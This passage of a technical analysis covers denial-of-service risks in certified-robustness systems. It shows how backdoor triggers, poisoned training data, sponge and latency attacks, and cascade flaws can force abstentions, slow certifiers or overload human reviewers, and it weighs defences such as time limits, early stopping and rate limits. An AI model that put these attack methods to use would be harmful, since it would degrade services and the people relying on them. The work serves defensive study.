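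An attacker can exploit this without any special technique or weakness in the model. A filter can stop at the first version it considers harmful, so the prompt that takes longest to process is a long, harmless one, which has to go through every check. Pasting in a long article would be enough, and an operator couldn't easily tell the attacker from a user who wants a summary. But this matters only if the operator uses the broader kinds of protection on long prompts, which the running times above already make impractical. A filter that protects only against adversarial endings makes the same number of calls for any prompt longer than 20 tokens.

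Kumar and colleagues also proposed faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these come without a guarantee. Some later certified methods for text, such as *AdaptDel*, use a fixed number of random samples instead of a complete list. The attacker can't raise that number by sending a longer text, although each run still takes longer.

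## When does a failed or slow certificate become a denial of service?

Some certificates can fail or run slowly without users noticing. The system becomes unavailable when these certificates create more work than the fallback or the hardware can handle. An operator therefore needs to know the capacity of both, and how much work an abstention creates on average.

### The average cost of abstaining

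In Lorenz and colleagues' formulas from the first section, a system with abstention rate a has an average quality of (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback and an average cost per request of c_model + a × c_fallback. With runtime certification, c_model must include the certifier's running time.

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and hand-written rules that answer when the model abstains are right 70% of the time. The system is then right 94.5% of the time at an abstention rate of 2%, and 82.5% at 50%.

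The quality formula assumes that the model is equally accurate on whichever inputs it still answers. The ImageNet results in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* suggest that its accuracy rises as it answers fewer. At a radius of 0.14, a smoothed network got certificates for 70% of the photographs, and 80% of those certified answers were correct. At a radius of 0.5, it got certificates for only 55%, and 87% of those were correct. The certifier mostly rejects images that are hard for the model, so the fallback receives harder images than average, but an attacker with a planted trigger can send it easy ones too.

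### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to review each input on which the model abstains. The number of reviewers it needs is

10,000 × a × 10 / 3,600 = 27.8 × a.

At an abstention rate of 2%, this comes to 0.56 reviewers, so one is enough. At 50%, it takes 14. The table adds some measured rates.

| Abstention rate | Where it comes from | Reviews per hour | Reviewers |
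|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Assumed normal rate | 200 | 1 |
| 10.7% | News articles, certified against a one-token edit, no attack | 1,070 | 3 |
| 29.9% | ImageNet photographs, radius 0.14, no attack | 2,994 | 9 |
| 50% | Assumed rate under attack | 5,000 | 14 |
| 59.2% | Traffic signs with a planted trigger, radius 0.005 | 5,920 | 17 |
| 100% | Digits with a planted trigger, radius 0.05 | 10,000 | 28 |

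The news and ImageNet figures come from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, and the trigger figures come from Lorenz and colleagues. The last two rows are for the case where every request contains the trigger.

A certifier that rarely fails leaves the operator more exposed to a sudden rise in abstentions, unless the operator pays for reviewers who are usually idle. If a model abstains on 2% of ordinary inputs and one reviewer handles them, an attack that makes it abstain on every input multiplies that reviewer's work by 50. An operator whose model normally abstains on 30% of inputs already employs nine reviewers, and the same attack would roughly triple their work.

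The cost in the formula rises smoothly with a, but a fallback of fixed size fails abruptly. Suppose one reviewer can handle 360 inputs an hour and normal traffic takes up 200 of them. An attacker who can force an abstention with every input needs only 160 requests an hour, or 1.6% extra traffic, to use the remaining capacity. Above that rate, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

Waiting times rise even before the abstention rate reaches 3.6%, the point at which the reviewer can no longer keep up. If requests arrive at random and review times vary as simple queueing models assume, the average wait is 12.5 seconds at an abstention rate of 2% and almost three minutes at 3.4%.

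The review backlog also outlasts the attack. An hour at a 50% abstention rate sends 5,000 inputs to review, and one reviewer completes 360 of them. Once the rate returns to 2%, the reviewer has time for 160 backlogged inputs an hour, so clearing the remaining 4,640 takes 29 hours.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Here that would require 28 reviewers for work that normally takes about half of one person's time, which would eliminate most of the savings from automation.

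### A car and an app store

Lorenz and colleagues describe two systems that an attacker could target in this way. One is a self-driving car whose manufacturer buys the software that recognises traffic signs. An attacker in the supply chain plants a backdoor that an inconspicuous sticker triggers. When any car with this software comes to a sign with the sticker, certification fails and the car asks the driver to take over.

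When a self-driving car hands control to its driver, the fallback can't run out of capacity, because each car has its own driver. The attacker can still switch off the self-driving feature, and the main danger is that a driver who wasn't paying attention has to react quickly.

A robotaxi has no driver, and a limited number of remote staff help the whole fleet, so requests can pile up when many cars need help at once. This happened during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some late responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power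 Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

There was no attacker in San Francisco, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars used a certifier. But the event shows that cautious requests for help can overload a shared fallback when the requests have a common cause. The staffing calculation uses an average rate of requests, and a common cause can push the actual rate far above it for a few hours. Stickers at several busy junctions could do the same to a fleet that relied on certificates.

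Lorenz and colleagues also describe an attack on an app store that scans every new app and update for malware. The store trains its scanner on public malware collections, which an attacker can poison. The trigger is a harmless-looking piece of code. When the scanner can't certify its answer, a person reviews the app.

The attacker can put the code into their own apps, or into a software library whose users then submit the trigger without knowing it. Suppose the store receives 10,000 apps a day, a review takes 30 minutes, and the scanner normally abstains on 1% of apps. The store needs about six full-time reviewers. If the library is in 10% of the apps and always triggers an abstention, the store needs 68. Without more reviewers, honest developers would have to wait longer for approval of their updates, including security fixes.

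Lorenz and colleagues didn't test either system. Their experiments with traffic signs used digital images with a white patch, and they didn't train a malware scanner. Reviewers might also detect the app store attack by noticing that most of the apps they receive contain the same library.

### When a slower computation makes a system fail

A slow certifier can cause a failure even if it eventually issues the certificate. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make neural networks slower or more expensive to run, and examines when such an attack makes the system around the network fail.

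They start with a simple model. A request normally takes a time T, of which one stage takes a share f. An attack makes that stage A times slower. If the stages run one after another, the whole request takes

1 + f × (A − 1)

times as long. The system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

Suppose a request takes 100 milliseconds and the deadline is 500 milliseconds. To make the request miss the deadline, an attacker has to make certification take more than 6 times as long if it accounts for 80% of the request time, or more than 81 times as long if it accounts for 5%.

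How much an attack slows a whole system depends on the share of the running time that the attacked part normally takes. In research on self-driving cars, an attack called SlowTrack made the software that follows objects from frame to frame 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system became only 28 times slower. These figures imply that tracking normally takes about 6% of the camera system's total time.

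Certification usually dominates the running time, so slowing it down lengthens the user's wait by almost the same factor. With smoothing at 2,000 runs per input, for example, certification takes more than 99% of the running time.

How much slowdown a system can tolerate depends on the gap between its normal running time and its deadline. TrackFlood, an attack on object tracking, made a system up to 1.47 times slower with changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, and the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of 32 levels, the system became up to 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. An app store that scans uploads overnight could probably tolerate a certifier that takes ten times as long, but a car could not.

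A limit on running time prevents endless delays, but any certificate that exceeds the limit then fails. Gu and colleagues describe a similar effect in a system that ran several models in sequence. The system defended against overload partly by limiting how much data could wait in line. Under attack, the operator had to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

An attacker can overload both the certifier and the people who review the inputs it fails to certify. Suppose the service with 10,000 requests an hour takes half a second on average to certify an input and gives up after 5 seconds. If an attacker sends 1,000 inputs an hour that all reach the limit, they take 5,000 seconds of computing time, as much as all the genuine traffic. They also create 1,000 reviews, which keep almost three people busy.

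An attack's effects can also build up over time. In the SlowTrack attack, false objects stayed in the tracker's memory from one frame to the next, and the average number of objects it followed rose from about 20 to 1,678. A certifier normally keeps no memory between inputs, so only the queue of waiting requests can build up.

When several users share a machine, a modest attack can slow responses for honest users. The closest parallel to runtime certification in the survey is GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small device answers when its model is confident and forwards the input to a cloud server when it isn't. Altered inputs lower the model's confidence, much as a degradation attack prevents a certificate. The attack multiplied demand on the cloud server by only 2.16, but the server was already close to its capacity, so the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests became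 2.3 to 12.8 times longer, depending on how the requests arrived.

The consequences of a late answer depend on how the system responds. In simulated drives, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues point out that a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision in a car designed to stop safely.

Their formula is only a rough guide, because real systems run some stages in parallel. Most papers on these attacks report only how much slower one component became. They leave out that component's share of the total time and the system's deadline, so a reader can't tell whether the system would have failed.

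### Slowdowns on networks without certifiers

Researchers have measured many cases in which inputs slow down ordinary networks. Early-exit networks stop after a few layers if their confidence is high enough, so easy inputs take less computation. The DeepSloth attack alters inputs slightly to prevent these early exits. Language models take longer when they have more text to process or write, and attackers can craft inputs, known as sponge examples, that make a model use as much time and energy as possible.

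| Network | How the input adds work | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Sponge examples, mostly through more text | About 30 times the energy and time |
| A commercial translation service | Sponge examples | Response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds |
| Image classifiers | Sponge examples that leave fewer zeros to skip | At most about 3% more energy in a later test |
| Early-exit image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 96% of inputs go on to a cloud server | From 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds |
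| Early-exit image classifier, Tiny ImageNet | 99.97% of inputs go on to a cloud server | From 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds |
| Early-exit language models | Fewer early exits | Up to 5 times slower |
| Neural ODEs, which repeat steps until the result is accurate enough | More steps | 335% longer |

The figures from the survey by Gu and colleagues show that attacks on running time work where the amount of computation depends on the input. It also depends on the input in branch and bound and adaptive smoothing. But the size of the effect varies greatly, and researchers who later tested image classifiers couldn't reproduce the original sponge results.

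Early-exit networks resemble adaptive smoothing most closely. In both, an attacker can cancel the savings from stopping early but can't push the computation above a known maximum. This is why the same attack multiplied the response time by about 22 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, where most inputs already needed the longer computation. Branch and bound has no comparable maximum except the operator's time limit, so the possible slowdown is larger.

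Attackers also do much worse when they don't know the target exactly. The Daily Swig's *DoS-style attacks can slow deep neural networks to a crawl* reports that DeepSloth removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits when the attacker knew everything about the model, and 5% to 45% otherwise. Gu and colleagues cite an independent test in which four attacks that overload object detectors with false objects didn't transfer to other versions or sizes of the same detector. An attack on a certifier would probably depend on the exact network, the radius and the certifier's settings.

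In the DeepSloth experiment with a cloud server, the attacker used about 2 milliseconds of computation on each input and caused a delay 1.5 to 5 times as long as that computation. (The Daily Swig reports this range as the increase in the system's response time, but Gu and colleagues correct this description.) Resending one slow image to a certifier would take the attacker even less computation per request.

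### Why a flood goes further against smoothing

A traditional denial-of-service attack floods a server with ordinary requests, while the attacks in the survey use inputs that each cause an unusually large amount of computation. With fixed-sample smoothing, even ordinary requests require that kind of heavy computation.

The table assumes a graphics card that can run a small model 10,000 times a second, somewhat slower than the one in Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests. It shows how many cards the service needs for its normal 10,000 requests an hour and for 100,000 an hour during a flood.

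| Model runs per request | Requests per card per hour | Cards for normal traffic | Cards for ten times the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no certificate) | 36 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 3 | 28 |
| 100,100 | About 360 | 28 | 279 |

Without certification, one card could handle almost 36 million extra requests an hour. With 2,000 runs per request, 8,000 extra requests an hour are enough to fill it, or a little over two per second. A few ordinary users could send that many. In practice, the difference is smaller because an uncertified service would reach other limits first, such as its network connection.

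Per-user rate limits also have to change. If each certified request takes 2,000 model runs, a limit of 60 requests a minute allows each user 120,000 runs a minute, compared with 60 without certification.

The flood also reaches the fallback, because the certifier abstains on some ordinary inputs. The service's nine reviewers can process 3,240 photographs an hour. At the ImageNet abstention rate of 29.9%, normal traffic sends them 246 fewer than that. An attacker could therefore overload them by sending the service about 820 extra photographs an hour, without altering any of them, while the graphics card could still handle thousands more.

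### Has it happened?

No company appears to have said publicly that its product runs a certifier on every input, and there seems to be no public record of an attack on such a system. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research was still at a low level of technology readiness and far from widespread use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which proposes a method that needs less computation, describes smoothing as often too computationally demanding to deploy. Gu and colleagues mention that an attacker could deny service by making a certifier abstain repeatedly, but they list this as a conceptual risk and do not measure its effect on a working system.

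The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that certified systems are safe from them, since there may be almost no such systems in use. Without recorded attacks, the figures above for reviewers and graphics cards are calculated from assumed loads, and the measured slowdowns come from other kinds of systems.

### What EU law requires

Lorenz and colleagues based their car example partly on the EU's proposed AI rules, which they read as requiring a fallback to human operation when a system's reliability is in doubt. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require them or set a minimum for how much of the load a fallback must carry.

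Article 15 also requires these systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. An attack that only forces abstentions doesn't make the answer wrong, but the general wording about performance probably covers it.

Neither example falls squarely under Article 15. Cars come under the EU's separate vehicle approval rules, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when updating those rules. Scanning apps for malware isn't among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

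The duties don't yet apply even to the systems that Article 15 does cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

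## Which defences limit the damage?

The simplest defence against a slow certifier is a time limit. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 requests an hour, an attacker sent 1,000 inputs an hour that all reached the 5-second limit, which used 5,000 seconds of computing time and created 1,000 reviews. If the operator lowers the limit to 1 second, the attack uses only 1,000 seconds but still creates 1,000 reviews, because the system abstains on every input that times out and sends it to a reviewer.

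A shorter limit also creates more review work when nobody is attacking. If 3% of genuine requests need between 1 and 5 seconds, the shorter limit sends 300 more to review every hour, which is almost a full-time job for one person. Gu and colleagues point out that this extra work depends on the limit the operator sets, not on the attacker's effort.

On a busy machine, a limit in seconds also lets the attack cause abstentions on inputs the attacker never touched, because slow inputs take processor time away from genuine ones, which then run out of time. An operator can avoid this by limiting the number of subproblems or noisy copies instead, since those counts don't depend on how busy the machine is.

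With randomised smoothing, limiting the number of noisy copies rules out few certifications at moderate radii. Suppose the system requires a vote share above 0.9, which corresponds to a radius of 1.28σ. By the earlier formula for the number of runs, an image needs a vote share of about 0.903 to be certified with 100,000 copies, 0.909 with 10,000, and 0.926 with 1,000. Cutting the limit from 100,000 to 1,000 therefore loses only the images with a radius between about 1.30σ and 1.45σ. At a required radius of 3σ, however, the system would always abstain with a limit of 1,000 copies.

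### Stopping before the time limit

Many certification runs that will time out show early signs that they will. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a program to recognise these signs. Every 10 seconds, it estimates whether the certifier will finish within its 600-second limit. If it is more than 99% confident that the certifier won't, it stops the run and reports "unknown", the same result as a timeout.

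The program uses measurements that are quick to collect. Some describe the problem at the start, such as the margin on the original input, the number of unstable ReLUs, the first lower bound and how close a quick attack came to changing the answer. Others describe the search so far, such as the number of subproblems, the share already settled and the current bound.

Across three certifiers and eleven sets of problems, early stopping cut the total running time by 64% on average. Among problems still running at the first check, the program stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5% of those that the certifier would have settled. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN.

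| Problems | Number | Settled without early stopping | Settled with it | GPU hours without | GPU hours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 960 | 868 | 868 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 980 | 979 | 969 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou set | 500 | 193 | 192 | 51.7 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 360 | 24.7 | 4.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 421 | 421 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

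The method saves the most time where the certifier fails most often. On the Marabou set, it cut the average time per problem from over six minutes to 18 seconds. On the small convolutional network, early stopping saved about 16 minutes of computing but lost ten answers. α,β-CROWN timed out only once on that network, so the program had too few timeouts to learn from.

These figures come from a simulation on recorded runs, not a live system. Collecting the program's training data also requires first running the certifier to its full limit on many problems. For the Marabou set, this takes about 41 GPU hours, nearly as much as the method then saves on 500 problems. A service that certifies inputs every day would soon make up this time, but a developer who certifies one test set would not.

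Early stopping could save a lot of time when an attacker sends slow inputs, because an input that the program stops at the first check takes 10 seconds instead of 600. But the system still abstains on that input, so the reviewers' workload doesn't fall.

Early stopping could also give attackers a new target. They could alter an input so that the program stops a proof that would have succeeded, forcing an abstention, or make a hopeless input look promising so that the certifier keeps working on it. Kaulen and colleagues did not test their program against an attacker, so an operator would still need a fixed limit on the certifier's work.

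### Limits before and after the expensive stage

A limit saves work only if it applies before the work happens. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with object detectors, which propose many candidate boxes around possible objects and then compare the boxes to remove duplicates. Some attacks make the detector propose many false boxes, which slows down the comparison.

In one test, researchers lowered the maximum number of boxes this stage could output from 300 to 10. Under four different attacks, the output fell from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, which is close to the normal number. But common software applies the maximum after making the comparisons, so the limit helps only later stages, and this stage can take as long as before.

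TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from frame to frame, limits the number of objects that enter each matching step. Against the SlowTrack attack, this limit alone cut the tracking time per frame from 139.9 milliseconds to 12.6. With two further measures that remove false objects, the time fell to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines fell from 100% to 0.7%.

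The limit protects only the steps that come after it. With a different tracker, which first computes a visual description of every object, that computation still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack. Even without an attack, TrackShield's strictest setting cut a standard tracking score from 57 to 15. TrackShield's developers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

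Limiting the number of subproblems in branch and bound limits the work, because each subproblem needs its own bounds. For the certified filter that checks shortened versions of a prompt, the operator has to limit the prompt's length. When the filter protects against one added block of up to 20 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt requires 19,811 calls. A 200-token limit would cap this at 3,811 calls, but the service would have to reject longer prompts.

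Limiting how many abstentions the certifier forwards each hour protects the reviewers but does not reduce certification time. An operator therefore needs separate limits for the certifier and the reviewers, and even those may not be enough. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay below every stage's limit and still overload the system as a whole, and they found no defence that researchers had shown to contain an attack across all stages.

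The operator can also give long searches a separate queue. The certifier would compute the first bound for every input immediately and run the search only on spare machines. Slow inputs could then delay each other, but not the inputs that the first bound certifies.

### The same cost for every input

Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks need the same amount of computation for every input, so an attacker can't slow them down, and both are fast. The graphics card described earlier, which runs a small model 10,000 times a second, could certify 36 million inputs an hour with a Lipschitz network. Interval bounds add about as much arithmetic as two more predictions, which would reduce this to about 12 million. Smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies per input would reduce it to 18,000.

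A constant running time also defeats an attacker who looks for slow inputs by timing the responses.

The alternative is slower. Mangal and colleagues report in their 2023 defence of certification that, on a small, adversarially trained network, leading certifiers in a 2021 competition needed up to five minutes per problem to settle up to 80% of the problems.

This defence lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the certified network in the 2026 test by Ladner and colleagues classified 83.5% correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of that network's images at 2/255. Interval bounds alone would certify fewer because they are looser.

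Lower certified accuracy means more abstentions even without an attack. At 66% certified accuracy, the system may abstain on up to 34% of its inputs, and the service with 10,000 requests an hour needs up to 10 reviewers. At 29%, the best CROWN-IBP result at 8/255 in the 2020 comparison, the system may abstain on up to 71%, and the service may need up to 20 reviewers. A fast certifier can therefore save money on machines but cost far more in staff.

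An operator can certify more inputs by running a slower certifier on those that the fast one fails on. This is safe as long as both certifiers check the same network, because a sound proof is valid whichever program finds it. But the running time then depends on the input again, so the slower certifier needs a time limit.

### Networks that are easier to certify

Developers can also shorten the search by training a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs. One way is to add a penalty to the training loss. For a unit whose input ranges from l to u, the penalty could be

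max(0, −l × u).

This penalty is positive only when l is below zero and u is above it, which is exactly when the unit is unstable. A range from −0.1 to 1.1 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a range from −0.6 to 0.6 gives 0.36. Training then tends to move the ranges away from zero.

Certified training has a similar effect without a separate penalty, as in the two matching networks that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake compared. A network still needs some unstable units, because if every unit is stable throughout a perturbation set, the network is linear there, which limits how well it can separate similar images.

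The developer should measure the ranges over twice the radius to keep the search short under attack. As with certificates, a unit that is stable throughout this larger region stays stable wherever an attacker of strength epsilon moves the input.

A developer can count the unstable units at 2 epsilon on a test set to get an upper limit on the number that any attack of strength epsilon can cause. This limit is useful only if few units are unstable, since each one can double the number of cases the verifier must check.

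Training a network to be easier to certify makes slow inputs rarer but does not eliminate them, and an attacker needs only one slow image to send repeatedly. This defence also does not help an operator who buys the network from the attacker, because the attacker decides how to train it.

### Why a second model can void the certificate

When a certified model abstains, an operator might try others before asking a person. This would leave fewer abstentions if the models fail on different inputs. A cascade does this by trying certified models in a fixed order and returning the first certified answer. However, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every model in it has a sound certifier.

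For example, suppose the input is a single number and epsilon is 0.2. Model 1 outputs B for inputs above 0 and A otherwise. Model 2 outputs A for inputs below 1 and B otherwise.

1. The genuine input is 0.1. Model 1 answers B but gets no certificate, because its answer changes at 0.
2. The system moves on to model 2, which answers A. This answer is the same from −0.1 to 0.3, so the system returns A with a certificate.
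3. An attacker changes the input to 0.25, a move of 0.15.
4. Model 1 answers B throughout the range from 0.05 to 0.45, so the system returns B with a certificate.

Each certificate is correct for the model that produced it, but the system's answer changed from A to B within epsilon of an input it had certified. The attacker succeeded by getting model 1's answer certified, so the system never reached model 2.

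The researchers tested this on real networks by attacking cascades of two to seven networks that another group had published in 2018. The table shows the share of test images that the best single network certifiably classifies correctly, the share claimed for the cascade, and the share the cascade still classifies correctly under attack.

| Images | Radius | Best single network | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
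|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

On MNIST, the attack found adversarial examples for up to 89% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. Seven of the 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST, had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single network, though Mangal and colleagues state that this almost always happened. On CIFAR-10, every cascade had higher accuracy under attack than its best network's certified accuracy. This doesn't show that those cascades are more robust, because a stronger attack could lower their accuracy but not the single network's certified accuracy.

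The 2022 paper proposes voting as a sound alternative. Every model classifies the input, and the class with the most votes wins. The result is certified only if the winner's certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any single other class. This is enough because the certified models can't change their answers within epsilon, and the winner would still lead if every uncertified model switched to the same rival.

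With three models, the vote can certify A if two models certify A and the third is uncertified, since 2 is more than 1. One certified vote is not enough when the other two are uncertified. If each model can certify half of the test inputs and the halves overlap in the right way, the vote can certify three quarters of them. Researchers found such gains difficult to achieve on realistic data. Voting also takes more computation than a cascade that stops at the first certificate, because it runs every model and its certifier on each input.

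A cascade can still serve as a fallback if the operator doesn't present its answers as certified. But the weakness in the example also arises when a person replaces model 2. Suppose the person correctly answers A on the genuine input, 0.1. If the attacker moves the input to 0.25, the system returns model 1's certified B, which is wrong, and never asks the person. Model 1's certificate is still valid, because model 1 would also have answered B at 0.1.

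### How many abstentions can an attacker force?

Lorenz and colleagues called for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For small changes to inputs, an operator can get such a guarantee by certifying the test set at twice the runtime radius before deployment. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the runtime check and the attack both use a radius of 1/255, at most 34% of similar images would fail if the certifier always finished. The service would then need 10 reviewers for the worst case instead of 28.

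This guarantee covers only genuine images that someone has altered slightly, not images that the attacker makes from scratch. An attacker with an account can send any number of images that lie on the boundary between two classes, and no sound certifier can certify them. The guarantee therefore limits how many honest requests an attacker can block, but not how much work they can create for the reviewers.

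Some theoretical work on abstention has the same gap. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) study learning algorithms that receive inputs one at a time and can abstain, while an attacker adds inputs to the stream. Both limit how often the algorithm abstains on honest inputs. The 2025 paper does not penalise abstentions on the attacker's inputs, but those abstentions matter most for an overloaded fallback. The results also concern algorithms that learn as they go, not certifiers for trained neural networks.

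Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, limit abstentions in a system that plans the maintenance of industrial machines. A monitor checks whether each prediction of a machine's remaining life is physically plausible and passes doubtful cases to a person. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of false alarms, such as 5%. The method then replays the complete records of healthy monitoring, machine by machine, and picks the smallest alarm threshold for which

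(sum of the false alarm rates + 1) / (number of machines + 1)

is at most 5%. With 99 machines, their false alarm rates can add up to at most 4, an average of about 4%. With fewer than 19 machines, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The method counts alarms over whole records because one false alarm makes others more likely. When Arunkumar and colleagues set the threshold by treating each reading separately, the monitor raised false alarms on 14% of normal readings in one test, almost three times the target. Operators of certified systems could make the same mistake by testing on unrelated images and then deploying on video, where one difficult scene can cause abstentions on many frames in a row.

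The 5% guarantee is an average over machines that nobody is attacking. It helps an operator plan normal staffing, but it does not bound the number of alarms an attacker can cause by tampering with the sensors.

Another approach is to count forced abstentions as failures when measuring a model. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) defines a total loss based on the worst outcome an attacker can force on each input, either a wrong answer or an abstention. The loss for an abstention depends on how far the attacker moved the input. Suppose an abstention counts as a full failure if the attacker moved the input by less than half of epsilon, and has no loss otherwise. The first section's linear model, with epsilon at 0.2, then fails on the input (0.5, 0.2), because changing each coordinate by 0.067 is enough to make it abstain. Ordinary certified accuracy would count the same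 input as a success.

This measure lets developers compare how easily attackers can make different models abstain, but it doesn't bound the abstentions caused by attacks outside the perturbation set. Nobody appears to have published a guaranteed limit on how many abstentions a planted trigger can cause, and tests on ordinary images can't measure the trigger's effect.

### Protecting the fallback

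Without such a guarantee, the safe choice is a fallback that can handle all the traffic. A set of rules or a simple model can do this for much less money than people can. An operator can also combine people and rules by sending the inputs the model abstains on to reviewers while they have time, and to the rules when they don't. An attack then lowers the quality of the answers but doesn't lengthen the reviewers' queue.

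When the reviewers are busy, the system should not return the model's uncertified answers. If it did, an attacker could overload the reviewers and then send adversarial examples, and the system would return the wrong answers that the certifier is meant to stop.

Per-user limits make it harder for one person to fill the queue. In the earlier example, the reviewer has time for 160 more inputs an hour than normal traffic requires. Suppose each user can send at most five abstentions an hour to review. A genuine user who sends 50 requests an hour, with a normal abstention rate of 2%, causes about one. An attacker now needs 32 accounts instead of one to use up the spare time, which is only a small obstacle if accounts are free.

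Gu and colleagues describe Bounded Escalation, a defence for systems in which a small device sends difficult inputs to a cloud server, the kind of system that the GateDrain attack overloads. It limits how much work each user can send in a given time. Logged-in users have reserved capacity and go first, and an optional overall limit applies to everyone who isn't logged in.

The per-user limits and the priorities protected logged-in users, but they didn't limit the total work an attacker could create with many fake identities. Adding the overall limit cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then rejected 52.1% of honest requests from users who weren't logged in, up from 2.8%. The small device answered those requests instead, which lowered the system's estimated accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%.

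This defence keeps the service running for some users by giving others worse answers. A certified system could divide its reviewers' time in a similar way, for example by reserving most of it for established customers. An attack would then mostly harm new customers.

Per-user limits don't help when honest people send the attacker's inputs. In Lorenz and colleagues' examples, drivers pass a traffic sign with a sticker on it, and developers submit apps that contain a poisoned library. Each of them causes only one or two abstentions. An operator can still rank requests by urgency, so that reviewers see security fixes before new games, and group abstentions by what the inputs have in common. If most of the apps waiting for review contain the same library, one reviewer can examine it once and then clear or reject the apps together.
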